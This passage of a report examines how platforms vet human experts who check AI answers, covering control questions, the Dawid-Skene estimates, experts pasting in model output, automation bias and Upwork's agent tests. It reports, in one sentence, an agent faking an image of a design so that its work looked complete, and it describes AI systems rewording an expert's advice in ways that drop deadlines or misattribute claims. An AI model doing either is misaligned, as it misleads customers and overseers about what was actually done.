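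0.077 + 0.202 + 0.261 + 0.220 + 0.136 + 0.066 = 0.962,

so she stays with a probability of 96 percent, and the platform removes about 4 percent of lawyers as good as she is. For a lawyer who is right 85 percent of the time, the same sum is 0.22, so 22 percent of these weaker lawyers stay.

| Test | Cost per lawyer at $15 a question | Lawyers right 95% of the time whom the platform removes | Lawyers right 85% of the time who stay |
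|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions, removal at three errors | $300 | 8% | 40% |
| 50 questions, removal at six errors | $750 | 4% | 22% |
| 100 questions, removal at ten errors | $1,500 | 3% | 6% |

Smaller differences in accuracy are harder to detect. If lawyers are removed after six errors in 50 questions, one who is right 90 percent of the time has a 62 percent chance of staying. A lawyer who makes three errors in 50 has an observed accuracy of 94 percent, but their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 99 percent.

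Whether the test is worth its price depends on how many weak lawyers there are. Suppose a platform has 100 lawyers, ten of whom are right 85 percent of the time and the rest 95 percent. Each answers 500 questions a year, and each error costs the tenant $200. A weak lawyer then costs tenants an extra 0.10 × $200 × 500 = $10,000 a year. Testing all 100 lawyers with 50 questions each costs $75,000 and removes about eight of the weak ones, along with three or four good ones. If good lawyers replace them, tenants save $78,000 in the first year. That is barely more than the test costs, and the platform pays for the test but doesn't receive the savings.

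Control questions measure accuracy only on cases that have an agreed answer. Questions on which competent lawyers disagree rarely make it into the pool, although the system sends many of them to experts. Experts who recognise a reused question will take more care with it than with a real one. If the platform's answer is wrong, the test penalises the lawyers who got it right.

### Second reviews

A second review sends the same case to another expert, who must not see the first answer. It works on live cases and needs no known answers. Three lawyers who are each right 85 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, give the right majority answer to a yes-or-no question with probability

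0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939,

or about 94 percent. The second and third lawyers cost $30 more and lower the expected loss on a $200 question by about $18, so the tenant should not pay for them. They become worthwhile when an error costs more than about $336.

Lawyers' mistakes are rarely independent, because they read the same outdated guide or overlook the same new ordinance. Suppose all three lawyers make the same mistake on one question in ten, and each is still right 85 percent of the time overall. On the other nine questions, each must then be right 94.4 percent of the time, and the majority is right 99.1 percent of the time. Over all ten, the majority is right 0.9 × 99.1 = 89 percent of the time, so the shared mistakes remove about half of the gain from adding two lawyers. If all their mistakes were shared, three lawyers would be no better than one.

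### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Second reviews can also show how accurate each lawyer is, even if nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, with an example in which several anaesthetists had assessed the same patients. The method alternates between estimating the right answers from the reviewers' accuracy and estimating the reviewers' accuracy from those estimated answers.

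Suppose lawyers A, B and C independently answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about deposits. All three agree on 54. A is alone against the other two on 8, B on 19 and C on 19. A simple version of the method goes like this:

1. Treat the majority answer as right in every case. A then has an accuracy of 92 percent, and B and C have 81 percent each.
2. For each case, calculate the probability that the majority is right, given those accuracies. When A is alone, the chance of this pattern is 0.08 × 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.052 if the majority is right and 0.92 × 0.19 × 0.19 = 0.033 if A is right. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.052/(0.052 + 0.033), or about 61 percent.
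3. Recalculate each lawyer's accuracy, using these probabilities as fractions of a right answer. For each case in which A was alone, A now gets credit for 0.39 of a right answer and the other two get 0.61 each. A stays at 92 percent, while B and C fall to 78 percent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

| Who disagreed with the other two | Cases | Chance that the majority is right, first round | Chance that the majority is right, final |
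|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 54 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| A | 8 | 61% | 21% |
| B | 19 | 92% | 97% |
| C | 19 | 92% | 97% |

A ends with an estimated accuracy of 97 percent, and B and C with about 74 percent each. From the third round onwards, the method gives A's answer a higher probability of being right than the answer B and C share when they outvote A. This is based on how often the lawyers agree. A gave the same answer as B in 73 cases and the same answer as C in 73, but B and C agreed with each other in only 62. The simplest explanation is that A is usually right and the other two make separate mistakes. A majority vote would have overruled A in eight cases, probably wrongly in six.

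Dawid and Skene's full version estimates a separate error rate for each possible right answer, along with how common each answer is. It could show, for example, that B sides with landlords too often. It needs more cases because it has more to estimate. Both versions assume that, for a given right answer, one lawyer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If lawyers share a misconception, the method counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

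Here the platform needs the 100 first answers anyway, and the 200 extra ones cost $3,000. Giving each of the three lawyers 50 control questions would cost less, $2,250, but this method uses the platform's real cases.

### Audits, ratings and removal

Unlike a second reviewer, an auditor sees the finished case, including the answer the customer received, and can notice a missed deadline or a rude reply. Because the platform picks the cases at random, the results apply to the expert's ordinary work. Audits can still miss rare, serious errors. If 50 audits find no serious error, the rate of such errors could still be as high as 6 percent, by the 3/n rule for clean audits.

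Auditors also make mistakes, and these count against good experts. Suppose an auditor reaches the wrong verdict on 5 percent of cases. A lawyer who is right 95 percent of the time then appears to be wrong on 9.5 percent of cases, even though she got half of those right. If the platform removed lawyers for six apparent errors in 50 cases, it would remove about 34 percent of lawyers like her, compared with 4 percent if auditors made no mistakes. A third expert should therefore confirm each alleged error before it counts, which adds about five reviews, or $71, for each good lawyer.

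Customers' ratings cost almost nothing and cover far more cases. They reveal rudeness, delay and answers that miss the question, but they are weak evidence of whether the legal advice was correct. The tenant asked a lawyer because she didn't know the law, so she can mainly judge whether the reply was quick, friendly and confident.

Customer ratings rank experts wrongly whenever customers penalise doubt more often than they discover errors. As an invented example, suppose customers give five stars to 90 percent of confident answers and 70 percent of hedged ones, whether or not the answers are correct. A careful lawyer who is right 95 percent of the time and hedges on the 30 percent of questions where the law is unsettled gets five stars on 84 percent of her answers. A colleague who is right only 85 percent of the time but never hedges gets five stars on 90 percent. Even if one wrong answer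 in ten is discovered before the customer rates it, and loses its five stars, the colleague still ranks higher, with 89 percent to her 84.

According to an undated copy of JustAnswer's help pages for experts, Comparably's *justanswer.com FAQs*, experts are paid for an answer after the customer gives it at least three stars, and lose the payment if the customer gets a refund. A lawyer who has to tell the tenant that her landlord may keep the deposit therefore risks losing the fee. To help experts look trustworthy, the pages also recommend a photograph in professional dress, such as a lab coat and stethoscope for a doctor.

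The ratings also barely vary. According to Feefo's *JustAnswer Adolygiadau*, which was showing purchases from November 2025, 2,459 of the year's 2,636 ratings had five stars and nine had fewer than three. These ratings are for the company, not individual experts, but if experts' scores bunch in the same way, they can't be used to tell a good lawyer from a mediocre one. Customers can also be satisfied without getting an answer. One Feefo reviewer, whose question went unanswered after a purchase in March 2025, called JustAnswer "a reputable site" because it gave a refund.

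Removing an expert is the only step that protects future customers, but it also makes any errors in the other checks permanent. A lawyer who is right 95 percent of the time and answers 50 new control questions every quarter has a 14 percent chance of being removed within a year. The platform could remove only lawyers who fail two sets in a row. That would spare nearly all good lawyers, but 39 percent of those who are right 85 percent of the time would stay. A less drastic option is to remove a lawyer from one category. If she fails on rent control but does well on deposits, the router can keep sending her questions about deposits, and the platform saves the cost of replacing her.

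### Experts who paste in AI answers

An expert paid by the answer can earn more by asking a language model and pasting in the result. Researchers have measured this mostly among people who do small tasks or surveys online, where it was common soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33 to 46 percent of MTurk workers used a language model to summarise research abstracts. In July 2023, in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) found that about a third of 168 workers on Prolific did the same. In a second experiment with 720 people, the estimated rate fell from 27.6 to 15.9 percent when the researchers directly asked people not to use AI and showed the text as an image, which is awkward to copy.

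By 2025, rates of AI use differed widely between marketplaces. Xu and Malkin measured it with software that recorded copying and pasting, and by asking participants whether they had used AI. By these measures, 8 percent of the people who took the standard survey on Prolific had used it, compared with 83.7 percent on MTurk. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true rate could be about 2 to 19 percent. Everyone in the study had an approval rate above 98 percent on their marketplace, so screening by approval rate would have admitted them all.

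Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. The share was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that the less experienced researchers had missed some. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in the survey.

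None of these people were lawyers answering under their own names. Professionals who could lose their licence may be more careful, or may be better at hiding it. Nobody appears to have published a measured rate for Pearl, Intuit, Humwork or any similar service.

Detecting AI use is difficult even where researchers control the whole task. Asking people doesn't help much. Only 11 of 31 people whom Veselovsky and colleagues had caught by near-certain signs admitted it, and every Prolific participant in Xu and Malkin's study denied it. Researchers in the 2026 survey relied most on speed and an AI-like style. But the people whom Xu and Malkin flagged were no faster than the others, with a median time of 607 seconds against 372. Pearl also promises fast checks, so a quick reply from one of its experts is no cause for suspicion.

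Xu and Malkin found that copying and pasting was the best sign of AI use, although they had no independent proof of who had used it. This sign is less suited to experts than to survey participants, because experts have good reasons to paste. Pearl (2025) profiles Matthew Rankin, an appliance technician who keeps a searchable library of common questions and answers open beside his live chats. A rule that flagged everyone who pasted into each reply could flag him.

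When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on MTurk, an estimated 27.5 percent of participants still used AI, and 29.4 percent gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question. Keystroke records were missing in 13.7 percent of cases, probably because participants had disabled the survey's tracking code. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human free-text answers from AI-assisted ones.

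Platforms' terms don't always forbid experts from using AI. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that Upwork's terms of 10 September 2025 allow freelancers to use generative AI but not to pass off its output as their own original work, particularly if the client has prohibited AI in the contract. Pearl gives its experts AI tools that write greetings, clarifying questions and closing messages. It also says that its experts check AI answers to rule out hallucinations, but this check would be of little use if the expert did it with the same kind of model.

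Banning experts from using AI could lower quality. In the 2023 experiment on Prolific, summaries that a classifier marked as AI-written kept 40.1 percent of the important keywords, compared with 31.2 percent for those marked as human-written. Among the latter, summaries by workers who had been told not to use AI kept fewer keywords than the rest. A platform that sells correct answers needs to know whether its experts add anything to what the model can do alone.

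An expert who copies answers from a similar model adds little. In the first section's example, the router sends 200 questions to experts, and 80 of the drafts are wrong. Suppose an expert pastes each question into a model that repeats 70 percent of the first model's mistakes, about what Althoubi measured between two wrong answers from one small model. The expert then approves 56 of the 80 wrong drafts, and customers believe that a person has checked them. A lawyer who is right on 80 percent of hard questions would correct about 64 of the 80. A very different model would do better than a similar one, as Tan and colleagues showed, but the platform can run one itself for a tiny fraction of the lawyer's $15.

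Copied answers can also distort estimates of other experts' accuracy. Suppose A is a lawyer who is right 95 percent of the time, while B and C paste in answers from a model that is right 75 percent of the time. B and C always agree, so they win every vote. The Dawid and Skene method rates both of them as perfect and A as right only 72.5 percent of the time, which is how often A agrees with them. A router that relied on those estimates would stop sending questions to A, the only one doing the work. The flagged answers in Xu and Malkin's study were also more polished and detailed than the rest, so customers' ratings would probably favour B and C too.

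Well-chosen control questions can remove most people who copy a model's answers, even if the platform can't detect the copying. If the platform draws the questions from easy cases that its model gets right 95 percent of the time, someone who pastes in that model's answers passes as often as a good lawyer. It should draw them from cases that the router escalated. Suppose the model is right on 60 percent of those and an honest lawyer on 80 percent. If the platform asks 50 questions and removes anyone who makes 15 or more errors, it removes about 6 percent of the honest lawyers and about 95 percent of the copiers. The strict limit of six errors would remove almost everybody on these questions.

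Another approach corrects for the model's influence when there are no known answers. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a score that gives workers credit only for information that AI answers to the same question don't contain. B and C would get no credit for agreeing with each other, because the model's answer fully predicts both their answers. Tests of the method's assumptions used two sets of subjective judgements and five language models, so its value for legal or tax questions is still unclear. The platform would also have to guess which models its experts use.

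### What Pearl, Intuit and Humwork publish about vetting

Pearl draws on JustAnswer's experts and says it checks their credentials and supports them with peer review and feedback. Onerep (2026), a company that sells a service that removes personal data from websites, summarises JustAnswer's published description as an eight-step process in which an outside service checks certificates, degrees and work experience. Once an expert has started, the process continues with customer ratings, peer reviews and secret shoppers. Secret shoppers are a form of control question, so by this account JustAnswer uses almost every check described above. In replies to reviewers on Feefo, JustAnswer also mentions a series of exams.

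JustAnswer doesn't appear to have published any results from its expert checks, or how many secret-shopper questions an expert gets, how many errors lead to removal or how many experts it removes in a year. Onerep warns customers that an expert may not be a specialist in the subject of their question. The FTC's court complaint (2026) describes the experts as people "whose credentials have been verified by JustAnswer", but the case is about billing, and the sentence describes the service rather than reporting an audit.

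Intuit is the most specific about whom it hires. According to its *FAQs* for applicants, a "tax associate" needs a PTIN and two seasons of paid experience with at least 30 returns a year, but no professional credential. A "tax expert" must also be a certified public accountant, a lawyer or an enrolled agent (a preparer licensed by the tax authority). New recruits get about ten days of training. An expert who is stuck during a call can message colleagues and have someone look at the customer's return in real time, but because the expert has to ask for this second review, it won't catch mistakes the expert hasn't noticed.

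Customers can easily get the wrong idea about those credentials. A reply on Intuit's forum, TurboTax's *credentials of Turbo Tax Live experts*, says that all TurboTax experts are accountants, enrolled agents or tax lawyers. That is true only if "expert" excludes the associates, and an Intuit recruiting page mentions specialists without credentials who answer customers' questions. TurboTax says customers see the expert's specific credentials when they connect, so they can check them, but only at that point.

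In *TurboTax Verified Pro*, Intuit also promises an automatic accuracy check of every return done by the independent preparers it calls Verified Pros. Software can find a sum that doesn't add up or an empty field, but it can't find income that nobody entered. Intuit pays associates an end-of-season performance bonus but doesn't say how it measures performance. It also doesn't seem to have published error rates for associates or credentialed experts. Comparing those rates would show whether the credential makes any difference.

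Humwork publishes the least about how it checks its experts. In its launch post on Y Combinator, it repeatedly calls its engineers, lawyers, scientists and other specialists "verified" without describing any checks, and it invites "exceptional" people in any of these fields to email the founders. Neither founder has a background in law or medicine, so they would need outside reviewers to judge whether a lawyer's answer was right. At $15 a question, giving 50 control questions to each of the 1,000 experts Humwork claims to have would cost $750,000.

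## Handing over the case and using the expert's answer

An expert who passes every check can still give a wrong answer if the case file leaves out a fact, because she usually knows only what the file contains about the customer. An AI draft in the file can also sway her judgement, and the AI system can change her answer before the customer reads it.

### What belongs in the case file

Surge AI, a company that sells expert-made data, tests AI agents on tax work in *DAYJOB* (2026). One customer in the test, Anna, moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. American homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly concluded that Anna would qualify on both dates, but left out that she would stop qualifying around the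 end of August 2027.

Suppose a platform sends Anna's question to a tax expert. Her profit is $100,000, which would be taxed at 15 percent. A good case file would look something like this.

| Part of the file | In Anna's case |
|---|---|
| The customer's own words | Her messages, unedited |
| Facts, each with its source | Moved in July 2022 (purchase contract), moved out August 2024 (her message) |
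| Relevant facts that nobody has asked about | Whether she has rented out the condo or recently sold another home |
| Place and dates | State of residence, the two possible sale dates |
| What she will do with the answer | Agree a closing date with the buyer |
| Reason for escalating | Confidence of 0.78, below the threshold |
| AI draft, hidden until the expert has formed a view | Both dates qualify |

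The file should leave out names and account numbers that don't affect the answer.

A model writing a summary is most likely to omit the third row. Suppose Anna lived in a house before she bought the condo, and in December 2024 she sold the house and excluded the profit from tax. Sellers can normally use the exclusion only once in two years. October 2026 is 22 months after the house sale and January 2027 is 25 months after it, so she would owe $15,000 in federal tax if she sold the condo in October and none if she sold it in January. The AI system never asked about other sales, so neither its summary nor its draft mentions the house. A competent expert working from the file would find that both dates pass the residence test and approve the draft.

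A wrong summary does a different kind of damage, because it can lead the expert to add an error while improving the draft. Suppose the model misreads Anna's message and writes that she moved out in August 2025. The expert notices that the draft has no deadline and adds one, August 2028, which is a year too late. Anna could lose the exclusion if she relies on that date.

The platform can catch the wrong date by showing Anna the summary and asking her to correct it before it goes to the expert. Upwork's connector for AI agents has a similar step. The agent turns the work under way into a job post, and a customer quoted in the press release says he has to confirm every action that changes anything. But Anna wouldn't notice that the house is missing, because she doesn't know it matters. To catch that, the platform needs experts to write a checklist for each category of question, so that the AI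 system asks every home seller about earlier sales.

Bad case files lower q, the expert's chance of being right in the cost rule. If an expert is right 95 percent of the time with a sound file and always wrong with a misleading one, and one file in ten is misleading, q falls to 0.855. With a $15 fee and a $200 error, the rule's threshold drops from 0.875 to 0.78. Control questions won't reveal the problem if the platform writes the case files for those questions by hand.

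The best evidence on AI-written case files comes from two Chinese hospitals. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot took the patient's history in about three and a half minutes and wrote a referral report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. In the comparison group, the 111 specialists saw only the patient's age and sex. Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes with the chatbot's report and 4.41 minutes without it, a reduction of 28.7 percent. The specialists rated the chatbot's report 3.69 out of 5 for help in coordinating care, compared with 1.73 for the usual report.

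The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, so a case file has to put the important facts first. Tao and colleagues also looked for signs of copying, and software couldn't tell the notes of doctors who had a report from the notes of those who hadn't. That is reassuring, but these doctors were with the patient and could ask about anything missing. The trial's main outcomes were time and ratings, so it doesn't show whether the diagnoses were more accurate.

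### Checking a draft or writing an answer

Verification mode is faster than answer mode, and the AI draft can save the expert from her own slips. The drawback is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. This bias causes two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes in a summary of earlier research. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag, as Anna's expert did.

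Sánchez describes the clearest measurement, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how readers respond to advice, not how well a real product works. An error rate of 12 in 40 would be high for a hospital's software, but it is close to the rate among drafts that a router sends to experts, which was 80 in 200 in the first section's example.

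Experts who answer before seeing an AI's answer sometimes still change theirs. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 cases, they moved to the AI's side of a 25 percent cut-off. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, so the advice did slightly more harm than good. The analysis is descriptive because too few cases remained after filtering to run the planned statistical tests.

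Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, an AI system that looks up guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers and citations and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

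Physicians were more likely to follow CORA's advice when they thought its citations supported it, whether the advice was right or wrong. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians gave up their own answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one citation supported CORA's, and in 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. The citations may not explain the whole difference, because the physicians rated them themselves, and someone already leaning towards CORA's answer may read its sources more generously.

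These results allow a rough comparison of the two modes. By Chanda and colleagues' counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those (34 percent). In the radiology experiment, the same share was 20 to 46 percent, depending on experience. The comparison uses the same 200 escalated questions, 80 of them with wrong drafts, and assumes that an expert's time costs $1.50 a minute. Writing an answer takes ten minutes and produces a right one 80 percent of the time. Checking a draft takes three minutes, and the expert turns 2.5 percent of the right drafts into wrong answers.

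| | Wrong answers sent | Cost of experts | Total cost at $200 per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer mode | 40 | $3,000 | $11,000 |
| Verification mode, expert corrects 60% of wrong drafts | 35 | $900 | $7,900 |
| Verification mode, expert corrects 35% of wrong drafts | 55 | $900 | $11,900 |

Verification mode is cheaper overall if the expert corrects more than about 41 percent of the wrong drafts. The threshold rises to about 54 percent where errors are so expensive that her time hardly matters. The physicians in Chanda's study and all but the most experienced radiologists fell below both thresholds. An expert who knows that the router sends her only doubtful drafts may be more suspicious than those doctors were, but nobody appears to have measured this on a commercial platform. A platform could measure it with control questions that contain planted mistakes.

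### When the pair does worse than one of them alone

Having an expert check an AI system's answers can also make them worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to the trade site Martech Zone, the experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and on average the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. MIT Sloan, where the researchers work, reports that combinations did best on tasks where people outperformed the AI system, and on creating content.

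When the AI system is more accurate than the person, a person with the final say tends to overrule it in the wrong cases. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) cites an experiment on spotting fake reviews in which AI alone was 73 percent accurate and giving people the final decision lowered the accuracy.

The medical trials since then have mostly used much better models, and the pattern has held. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two that followed the GPT-4 diagnosis trial Sánchez reported. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than doctors without it but took longer, and did no better than GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with an AI system than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but neither arrangement clearly beat the AI system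 alone. Chanda's figures also fit the pattern, since the paper's counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5 percent of decisions, about five percentage points more than the physicians who had its help.

All these trials gave every case to both the doctor and the AI system, whereas a router sends the expert only cases in which she should have the advantage. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations do well under these conditions. But choosing those cases depends on good estimates of p and q, and the estimates of q may be out of date for many experts. A platform therefore needs three accuracy figures for each category of question: the model alone, the expert alone and the expert with the model's draft. If the model alone is the most accurate, paying an expert to check its answers makes them worse, although a licensing rule may still require an expert.

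### What an expert can check in three minutes

Pearl doesn't say whether its three-minute average starts when the draft appears or when the expert opens it. If the average includes the time it takes to find an expert, which Pearl's blog claims is under two minutes at the median, the expert may have close to one minute left for reading.

An expert who reads about 240 words a minute needs about two minutes for a 250-word draft and a 250-word summary. In a three-minute review, that leaves her a minute to notice that the draft cites the wrong state's law, gives 30 days for a deadline she knows to be 21, or answers a different question from the one the customer asked. She wouldn't have time to read a 5,000-word lease, which takes about 20 minutes, or to look up whether a city ordinance overrides state law. An experienced tax expert would probably notice that Anna's draft had no deadline. She might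 also think to ask Anna about other home sales, but Anna might take longer than three minutes to reply.

Three minutes can be enough when someone has prepared the case. Consultations in the Chinese hospitals lasted about that long, but the specialist could question the patient. Upwork's reviewers, whose work the next part describes, wrote checklists of 5 to 20 items. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UpBench*, told them to write items that take less than one or two minutes to verify. At a minute each, a reviewer could check three items in Pearl's average time.

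An average review time can also hide whether hard cases get enough attention. Experts who approve 80 percent of drafts after one minute and spend ten minutes on the rest average 2.8 minutes, the same as experts who spend 2.8 minutes on every draft and give the hard cases too little time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists under time pressure gave in to wrong advice about 7 percent of the time, no more often than without it, but their estimates were further from the truth when they did. People also defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Pearl could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how long its experts spent on drafts that later proved wrong, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

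### Upwork's tests of AI agents with expert feedback

Upwork has published the largest test of what an expert's review adds to an AI agent's work. It also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the experts' labour. In November 2025 Rabinovich, Upwork's chief technology officer and a co-author of the research paper, announced in *Upwork’s New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost* that agents completed up to 70 percent more jobs with expert help.

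Yi and colleagues tested agents built on three 2025 models on 322 jobs that Upwork clients had paid freelancers to do, ranging from spreadsheets and translations to engineering drawings. All were simple, fixed-price jobs. Nearly all cost less than $500, and jobs of this kind make up less than 6 percent of Upwork's business. For each job, an expert freelancer wrote a checklist of pass-or-fail criteria and marked some as critical or important. The agents worked without web access, and a job counted as complete only if it passed every critical and important criterion. If it failed, the agent tried again with the expert's comments on each criterion.

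| Model | Jobs completed alone | After one expert review | Failed jobs rescued among those retried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

The advertised 70 percent is GPT-5's gain of 14 percentage points divided by its low starting rate. The gains varied a lot between categories. Claude's completion rate on data science rose from 64 to 93 percent, but on only 14 jobs, and Gemini's didn't change.

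It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the experts. Yi and colleagues didn't have the agents retry without feedback, so some of the jobs that succeeded after feedback might have succeeded anyway. They also didn't measure how often two reviewers agreed. According to Upwork's description, the freelancers who gave the feedback also scored the results, so they may have been more likely to pass a version that followed their own advice. One sample checklist on the same page, for a medical blog post, seems to describe the original freelancer's work instead of the client's request. It includes a length of 621 words and a particular doctor's name, although the client had asked for 500 words and promised to supply the topic later.

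VentureBeat reports that the reviewers took about 20 minutes per round. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* gives 14.5 minutes for runs with human help and 3.6 without, so the two sources probably measure different things. By Yi and colleagues' formula, which is another form of the cost rule, a review is worth paying for if the job is worth more than the added cost divided by the added chance of success. The reviewers had together earned just over $1 million in 96,000 hours on Upwork, or roughly $10 an hour. At that rate, 20 minutes cost $3.33, and a review is worth paying for on jobs worth more than $24 with GPT-5 or $29 with Claude. At the $90 an hour in the example above, the thresholds are $214 and $261, both higher than the price of about nine in ten jobs in the set.

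Upwork's comparison leaves out the expert working alone, who by definition had already completed every job to the client's satisfaction. The agent with expert feedback therefore probably did worse than the better of the agent and the expert working alone, which is the standard Vaccaro and colleagues use. The agent with feedback may still be the cheaper choice for a client who can accept that half the jobs fail.

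Upwork's results page still showed only these three models in August 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with newer ones. Independent tests show how much agents have improved without expert help. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a much harder test than Upwork's, with 240 projects collected from Upwork freelancers that took a median of 11.5 hours of human work. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5 percent when the index came out to 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 less than eight months later. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 percent and notes that judges had scored only 218 of the projects, so the true rate could be as low as 14.6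 percent. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the best model completed 45.9 percent of 122 professional tasks and GPT-6 Astra completed 42.6 percent.

Agents this much stronger may gain less from an expert, or more because they can act on better advice. The Center for AI Safety now has a second AI agent criticise each result until that agent accepts it, and reports that this improves the work, which supports the suspicion that part of Upwork's gain came from the second attempt. But its AI judges are poor substitutes for people, and rated GPT-5.5 almost three times as successful as human judges did. In one project GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and only someone who opened the underlying 3D model would have noticed. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that the tasks in such tests are well defined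 and largely self-contained, so high scores would not mean that agents can do whole jobs. Escalated questions are often badly defined, as Anna's was.

### From the expert back to the customer

The expert's answer often goes back through the AI system before it reaches the customer. Suppose Anna's expert did ask about the house and wrote: "Close in January, not October, because you used the exclusion in December 2024. Don't let it slip past August 2027." A model asked to make this friendlier could shorten it to "Our tax expert recommends selling in January or later." The new sentence is easier to read, but it drops the deadline and attributes to the expert something she didn't write.

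The AI system can also add to the answer. If it puts the expert's two sentences above three paragraphs of its own about state tax, and says at the top that a tax expert reviewed the case, Anna will reasonably assume that the expert approved all of it. The system may instead fail to act on the answer. In Upwork's tests, about four in five failed jobs were still incomplete after an expert had listed what was wrong. Some agents may have ignored the comments, and others may have been unable to carry them out. People Managing People points out that the sample jobs on Upwork's page include a spreadsheet of sales contacts that failed both before and after the expert's feedback. At Humwork, the expert writes straight into the agent's thread and may never see what the agent did with her advice.

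A platform that measures accuracy on what the expert typed will therefore overestimate the accuracy of the answers customers receive. If rewording makes one right answer in 20 wrong, customers of an expert who is right 95 percent of the time will receive right answers about 90 percent of the time. With the misleading files from Anna's example as well, that falls to about 81 percent.

The expert can decide before she sees the AI's draft. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research that found this reduces over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate the problem, since the physicians in Chanda's study decided first and still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. So that her first decision affects the outcome, the software can record it in one line, compare it with the draft, and send disagreements to a second expert. If she is right on 80 percent of escalated questions and the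 drafts are right on 60 percent, with independent mistakes, they will disagree on at least 88 of 200 questions. At $15 each, the second opinions would cost at least $1,320.

Explaining the AI system's reasoning is cheaper but less reliable. According to the same summary, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easy compared with doing the task, but can increase it otherwise. Paying experts for accuracy does not fully solve the problem either. Sataua (2026), in *Meet ChatTJB, the ‘AI’ chatbot with no AI*, reports that people in experiments by Shaw and Nave at the Wharton business school scored 15 percentage points lower with wrong AI advice than with no AI. Incentives and feedback did not eliminate the effect.

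The simplest way to keep the AI system from distorting the expert's answer is to show Anna the expert's exact words in a separate block. Software can check that the text matches what the expert typed, at almost no cost. But the expert then has to write for Anna instead of for a model that will edit the answer. If that takes three more minutes, it adds $4.50 per question. The AI system can also still contradict the expert in the paragraph below the quotation.

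The stronger protection is for the expert to approve the exact message the customer will receive, and for any later change to cancel that approval. If approval takes her two minutes at $1.50 a minute and keeps the customer waiting five more minutes at $0.50 a minute, it costs $5.50. On a $200 question, this is worth paying if rewording would otherwise spoil more than about 3 percent of answers. However, the expert is again checking a machine's draft, and she may skim it because it contains her own advice. For an agent that writes code or contracts, approving the final text means reviewing the finished work. If that takes 20 minutes, as Upwork's reviews do, it costs $30, twice the price of the original answer.

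## Telling users who is answering and what it costs

A customer can only give an expert's words the right weight if she knows whose words they are. When a platform offers to escalate a question, the customer has to decide whether to pay and how far to trust the reply. For that she needs to know:

- whether a person or an AI system is writing
- the person's qualification, and the state or country that licensed them
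- whether the person will write the answer or only check a draft
- the price, including any later charges
- how to stop paying

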